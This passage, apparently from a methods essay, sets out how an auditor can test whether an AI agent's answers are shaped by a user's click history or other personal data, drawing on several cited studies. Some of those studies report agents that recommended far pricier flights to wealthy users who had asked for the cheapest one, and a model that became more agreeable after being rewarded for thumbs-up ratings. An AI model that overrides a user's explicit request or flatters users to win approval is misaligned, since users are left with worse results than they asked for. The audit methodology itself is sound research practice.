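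One check is to swap in another user's history, as Shin and colleagues did. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *APeB* with real shopping sessions from a video platform that also sells products. A model had to pick the product a shopper bought over a similar one the shopper had only viewed. GPT-5.2 was right 70.8% of the time with only the search query, and 83.1% of the time when it also had the shopper's viewing and purchase history. With another shopper's history it scored 68.1%, so the gain came from what the history contained. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, where another user's history did slightly worse than an empty one.

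The auditor has to choose the replacement history carefully, because another person's clicks have effects of their own. A keen gardener's history might bring gardening sites into the melatonin answer and so increase the distance between the source lists. Counting shop blogs avoids that problem. A replacement can also be too similar to the original. In *When History Misleads*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped in histories from users with much the same mix of interests, which is a good way to test whether a model uses details specific to one person. But if the auditor replaced one supplement buyer's clicks with another's, the shop blogs would probably stay, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the clicks had no effect.

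A neutral history avoids both problems. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents persist with a failing approach because of the work they have already put in. It compares the behaviour of an agent given a record of ten dead-end steps with that of agents given no record or a neutral one of the same shape and length.

Even a clean comparison doesn't show whether the personal data affected the agent itself or a site it contacted. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Google could pass a user's information to an advertiser, whose response could then change which adverts Google shows. A retrieval agent might likewise send a shop a query that reflects the user's clicks, and the shop might reorder its products in response. The auditor has therefore tested the agent together with every site it contacted, and should say so unless the logs show which of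 them caused the difference.

### Premise 2: the divergence exceeds run-to-run variation

However small the p-value from a permutation test, the provider can reply that the difference arose by chance, and nobody can prove otherwise from outside the system. Tschantz and colleagues prove that any method that sees only a system's inputs and outputs, and ever reports that a system uses certain data, will be wrong about some possible system. A system that ignores the data could have given exactly the answers the auditor collected, in the same order. The auditor can only make such a coincidence very unlikely, for instance by repeating the whole comparison with fresh runs.

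Repeating the runs doesn't help if the audited and reference runs always differ in something besides the personal data. Suppose the auditor uses one account for all the audited runs and another for all the reference runs, and the provider is testing a new ranking on the first account. The difference will recur in every run, and the p-value will be tiny even if the personal data has no effect. To avoid this, the auditor sets up several identical accounts and randomly chooses which ones get the click history, as in a drug trial.

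### Premise 3: the engagement data caused it

Different kinds of personal data often carry the same information. Someone who clicks on supplement shops has probably also mentioned supplements to the agent, which may have stored a note that the user is "interested in supplements". If the auditor deletes only the clicks, the note may keep the shop blogs in the answer, and the clicks will seem to have had no effect. If the auditor restores only the clicks to the run without personal data, the blogs may return, although the note alone would also have brought them back. The auditor therefore needs to run both tests.

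| Deleting only the clicks removes the blogs | Restoring only the clicks brings them back | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The clicks caused the change |
| Yes | No | The clicks matter only in combination with other data |
| No | Yes | The clicks are enough, but other data has the same effect |
| No | No | Other data caused the change |

The stored note complicates this because the agent may have written it based on the clicks, and deleting the clicks doesn't delete the note. The auditor needs evidence of where the note came from before attributing its effect to the clicks. Ideally, the provider would rebuild the agent's memories without the click records, and the auditor would rerun the session with the rebuilt memories.

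An outsider who can't delete the user's personal data has to infer from the agent's choices whether it is using that data. If an agent keeps suggesting vegetarian restaurants to someone who never mentioned a diet, it may have a record that they are vegetarian. But Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, warn that an agent may also repeat a choice because of the request or its general habits. They test the explanation by changing the task, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering, again without naming a diet. A vegetarian menu would support the explanation, but an agent that suggests vegetarian food to everyone would produce the same menu, so a rerun without the data is stronger evidence.

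### Premise 4: the change does not serve the request

The size of an excess divergence doesn't show whether the data did harm, because a large effect may well be a helpful one. Yin and colleagues took real histories from a content platform and, across 1,600 requests, hid one event at a time from two recommendation models. They recorded how much the prediction changed and whether the event had raised or lowered the score of the item that the user went on to click. The two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.045 and 0.002. The most influential event in a history was no more likely to have helped than one picked at random, within the margin of error.

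Requests that state a limit provide the clearest evidence, because anyone can check whether the answer meets the limit. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a user who has watched a video about braised pork ribs asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes under 30 minutes. The video leads the model to rank a three-hour beef stew higher.

They measured this kind of failure on requests that named a category when at least half of the user's classifiable history fell outside it. The two models that used histories filled 29.0% and 25.4% of their recommendation slots with items outside the requested category. Versions trained further on requests alone did so in 20.5% and 18.6%. But when nothing in the history conflicted with the request, those versions were slightly worse at finding the item the user clicked. The history therefore helped with some requests and made results worse for others. The models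 were trained separately, so this comparison is less direct than rerunning one model without the history.

If a request states no limit, someone has to judge whether the change serves the request, using the tests for legitimate personalisation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asked for resources on Indian classical music theory, with a focus on raga. The agent recommended relevant ones but linked its answer to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. The digression doesn't serve the request, but the failure is mild because the user still got what they asked for. It would have been more serious if the old interest had displaced the resources on raga.

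### Why an engagement objective does not follow

Even if all four premises hold, the auditor cannot conclude that the agent has an engagement objective, because an agent can use engagement data without having one. An agent can also have an engagement objective without using this user's data.

| | No engagement objective | Engagement objective |
|---|---|---|
| **This user's engagement data affects the result** | A shopper types a vague query, and their past purchases help the agent find the product they mean | The agent cites more of the shop blogs that this user tends to click on, so that the user keeps coming back |
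| **This user's engagement data does not affect the result** | The agent answers the melatonin question from its wording alone and cites systematic reviews | The agent gives everyone the same sensational article about melatonin because most people click on it |

The shopping sessions from Yang and colleagues illustrate the top-left cell. Shoppers often began with a query such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), which could mean almost any clothes. The models were instructed to find what the shopper needed, and the shopper's history helped them do it. The evidence is imperfect because success meant a purchase, and what people buy depends partly on what the platform showed them.

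Clicks can also help a search engine learn what a query means. In an eye-tracking study described in *Query Chains*, people typed 2.2 related queries on average, rewording as they went. If someone searches, finds nothing useful, rewords the query and then clicks, that click is evidence of what they wanted the first time. The evidence is imperfect because people looked at the top two results about equally often but were much more likely to click the first.

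The case in the bottom-right cell requires no personal data. Yin and colleagues tested models trained on users' clicks, and even the versions given no history broke the user's limit in about a fifth of their recommendations. Training on clicks may have contributed, or the models may just have made mistakes. Training can also give a model other goals that affect every user. For example, GPT-4o became more agreeable when OpenAI rewarded it for thumbs-up ratings.

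Deleting the click history moves the agent from the top row of the table to the bottom row but leaves it in the same column. A difference between the runs shows that the user's data affected the agent's output, which could happen in either column. To find out whether the agent has an engagement objective, the auditor needs evidence about its goals, such as the reward signals used in training, the weights in the ranking code, or a comparison of two versions that differ only in the objective.

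### An experiment with wealthy and poor users

The closest experiment to this audit is *Et Tu, Brute?*, from September 2026. Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 trials with 13 models. In each trial, a simulated user asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The 32 users covered every combination of five attributes with two values each (finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood). In the control, the agent knew nothing about the user. In other conditions, it could see the whole profile, look up attributes with or without one blocked, or read the user's emails.

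When the agents had access to personal data, the flights they recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average than those in the control, and the flights they recommended to poor users cost $51 less. The two groups were the same size, so an auditor who looked only at the overall average would have seen a rise of just $17.

When the request expressed no preference about price, the wealthy users' flights moved up the price list by 36 percentile points, while the poor users' flights hardly moved. Priyanshu and colleagues describe this asymmetry as upselling, but it may partly reflect what the control agent recommends by default. If the agent already recommends cheap flights when it has no personal data, it can't recommend much cheaper ones to a poor user.

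The comparison with the control tests premise 1 less cleanly than the comparison between wealthy and poor users, because the control agent had no profile, whereas the wealthy and poor users had profiles of the same form. For the main comparison, the researchers paired each wealthy user with a poor one who shared the other four attributes. When Claude Opus 4.8 could look up the whole profile, it recommended flights that cost $198 more to wealthy users than to poor ones, the largest gap of any model. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with enough valid trials. Permutation tests on the pairs showed that chance was an unlikely explanation, which supports premise 2.

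Testing Premise 3 would require engagement data, which the experiment didn't include, but the researchers could test which attribute was responsible for the price gaps. Blocking the financial attribute reduced the gap in flight prices from $198 to $4 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from $177 to $17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking employment instead raised the gaps to $224 and $197. For insurance, blocking employment raised GPT-5.5's gap from $122 to $171 a month. The researchers suggest that the models gave more weight to the financial information that remained.

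This doesn't show that hiding people's finances would protect them. In the experiment, executives were as likely to be poor as hourly workers, and once the researchers blocked the financial attribute, nothing else in the profiles distinguished the wealthy group from the poor one. The gap between the groups would have fallen to about zero even if the agents had steered executives towards expensive flights. In real life, income is correlated with occupation and neighbourhood, so an agent could estimate it from either. The researchers could test for that by comparing executives with hourly workers while the finances stay hidden.

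Premise 4 depends on what the user asked for. If the user says only "Find me a flight", a more expensive recommendation can serve the request, because a wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight or a better cabin. If the user asks for the most comfortable flight, a higher price may be unavoidable. But if the user asks for the cheapest flight, their wealth doesn't change which flight that is. Of these requests, only the last shows that the agents acted against what the user wanted. In one example, an agent with no personal data found a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's data, it read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket.

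When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's five recommendations cost an average of $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. Five flights can't all be the cheapest, but the poor users' results show that the list contained much cheaper flights than those recommended to wealthy users. The models' responses rarely mentioned any trade-off between price and other factors.

The paper gives no control price for this request, so the $208 difference is the gap between wealthy and poor users, which may not equal the amount that personal data added to the wealthy users' fares. An auditor could measure the failure more directly by comparing each set of recommendations with the five cheapest flights on the list. The gap was much smaller for other models, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

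A numerical limit reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any remaining gap wouldn't prove that an agent broke the limit, because a $190 flight and a $130 flight both meet it.

The experiment also supports the case against inferring an objective from a difference between the runs. Nobody told the agents to recommend expensive flights, and nothing in the experiment rewarded them for it. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect the models took "cheapest" to mean cheap relative to what the user could afford. If so, personal data can lead an agent to act against a request even when it is trying to help.

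The results may not carry over to click histories, which the synthetic users did not have. Each user made a single request and had emails and a profile that described them as either plainly rich or plainly poor. A click is a much weaker signal than a line in a profile, and in the experiments by Shin and colleagues, agents gained far less from recorded behaviour than from stated preferences. The effect of clicks might therefore be smaller, or an auditor might need more runs to detect it.

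### When the runs do not differ

If the auditor finds no excess divergence after enough runs to detect even a modest one, this rules out a large effect of this user's data on this request, for this version of the agent and on the auditor's chosen measure. It can't show that the agent never uses the data. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no outside test can establish this with certainty, since a system might use the data only in situations the auditor never tried. A null result also can't rule out an engagement objective that affects both runs equally.

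The agent's logs can help explain a null result. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, two small models showed almost no difference between wealthy and poor users' flights. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the financial attribute in only 30.2% of trials, so it often lacked the information. GPT-5-nano looked it up in 87.1% of trials, and the gap was still only $13. When the researchers put the whole profile in GPT-5-nano's prompt, the gap rose to $64, so the $13 result would have been a poor guide to a product that always includes the profile.

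More data doesn't necessarily produce a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a gap of $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. The researchers suspect that the other emails diluted the effect of the financial ones. An auditor who tested only the full inbox would have underestimated the effect of access to just two emails.

Earlier audits of search engines had similar problems. In one experiment, Hannák and colleagues had each account make 100 searches a day that suited its invented user, followed by 120 standard test searches, and click on results. They found no personalisation from the clicks, but worried that such varied activity gave the search engines no clear pattern to learn from. So they ran a simpler test with one news site per account, where clicks also had almost no effect.

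*Don't let Google know I'm lonely!* (2015) seems to contradict this. The researchers estimated how much Google had learned about a user's interest in sensitive topics, with and without clicks on relevant links. The scores were higher with clicks for every topic, from 30% higher for bankruptcy to 451% higher for prostate problems. Both findings could be right, because a search engine may learn from clicks without changing the rank of a news site. But the researchers ran the searches without clicks only once, so some of the increase may be noise.

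The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Tschantz and colleagues describe a study by Guha and colleagues in which Google showed many more adverts for nursing schools to a profile that appeared to belong to a gay man. Someone who counted only adverts with an obvious link to sexuality would have missed this. In the melatonin session, an auditor who counts only shop blogs could miss a change in which trials the agent cites.

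Before relying on a null result, the auditor should check that the test can detect an effect, for example by adding a fact that ought to change the answer. If a user asks for "restaurants I'd like", a stored note that they are vegan should change the recommendations. If the recommendations stay the same, the data may not be reaching the agent, and the auditor shouldn't conclude anything from the null result. If they change, stored notes are reaching the agent, but the auditor still needs a similar check for click histories, which may reach it by another route.

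### Wording the findings

The table shows how to word each claim about the melatonin session and what evidence the claim needs. "Excess" means excess divergence, or the equivalent difference in the number of shop blogs.

| Results | What the audit report can say |
|---|---|
| No significant excess, with a wide range of plausible values | "We could not determine whether personal data affected the answer." |
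| Plausible values all close to zero, and the test detected a deliberate change in the same kind of data | "Any effect of this user's data on the sources was small. We did not test for an engagement objective." |
| Significant excess, but a neutral history has the same effect | "Adding a history changed the sources. We found no evidence that its content mattered." |
| Significant excess, and a neutral history has no such effect | "This user's personal data changed the sources. We do not know which data was responsible." |
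| Deleting only the clicks removes the shop blogs, and restoring only the clicks brings them back | "The user's click history caused the service to cite more shop blogs." |
| The same, and blind judges find that the blogs make the answer worse | "The user's click history led the service to cite sources that served the request less well." |
| The excess comes from a preference that the user confirmed, and it passes the three tests of legitimacy | "The service used personal data in a way that served the request and that the user had accepted." |
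| Shop blogs appear in both sets of runs, but other companies' agents do not cite them | "The service cites shop blogs even without this user's data. We do not know why." |
| Training records or ranking code show that the provider rewards clicks or return visits | "The provider trains or ranks for engagement." |

The last finding can appear beside any of the others, but it doesn't show that the objective caused the shop blogs to appear.

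The auditor should also word the finding to match the number of sessions. If they tested only the melatonin question, they should write "the service cited more shop blogs in answer to this question" instead of "the service cites more shop blogs". Unless the effect is very large, they should tell the user only that the clicks made the service more likely to cite the blogs.
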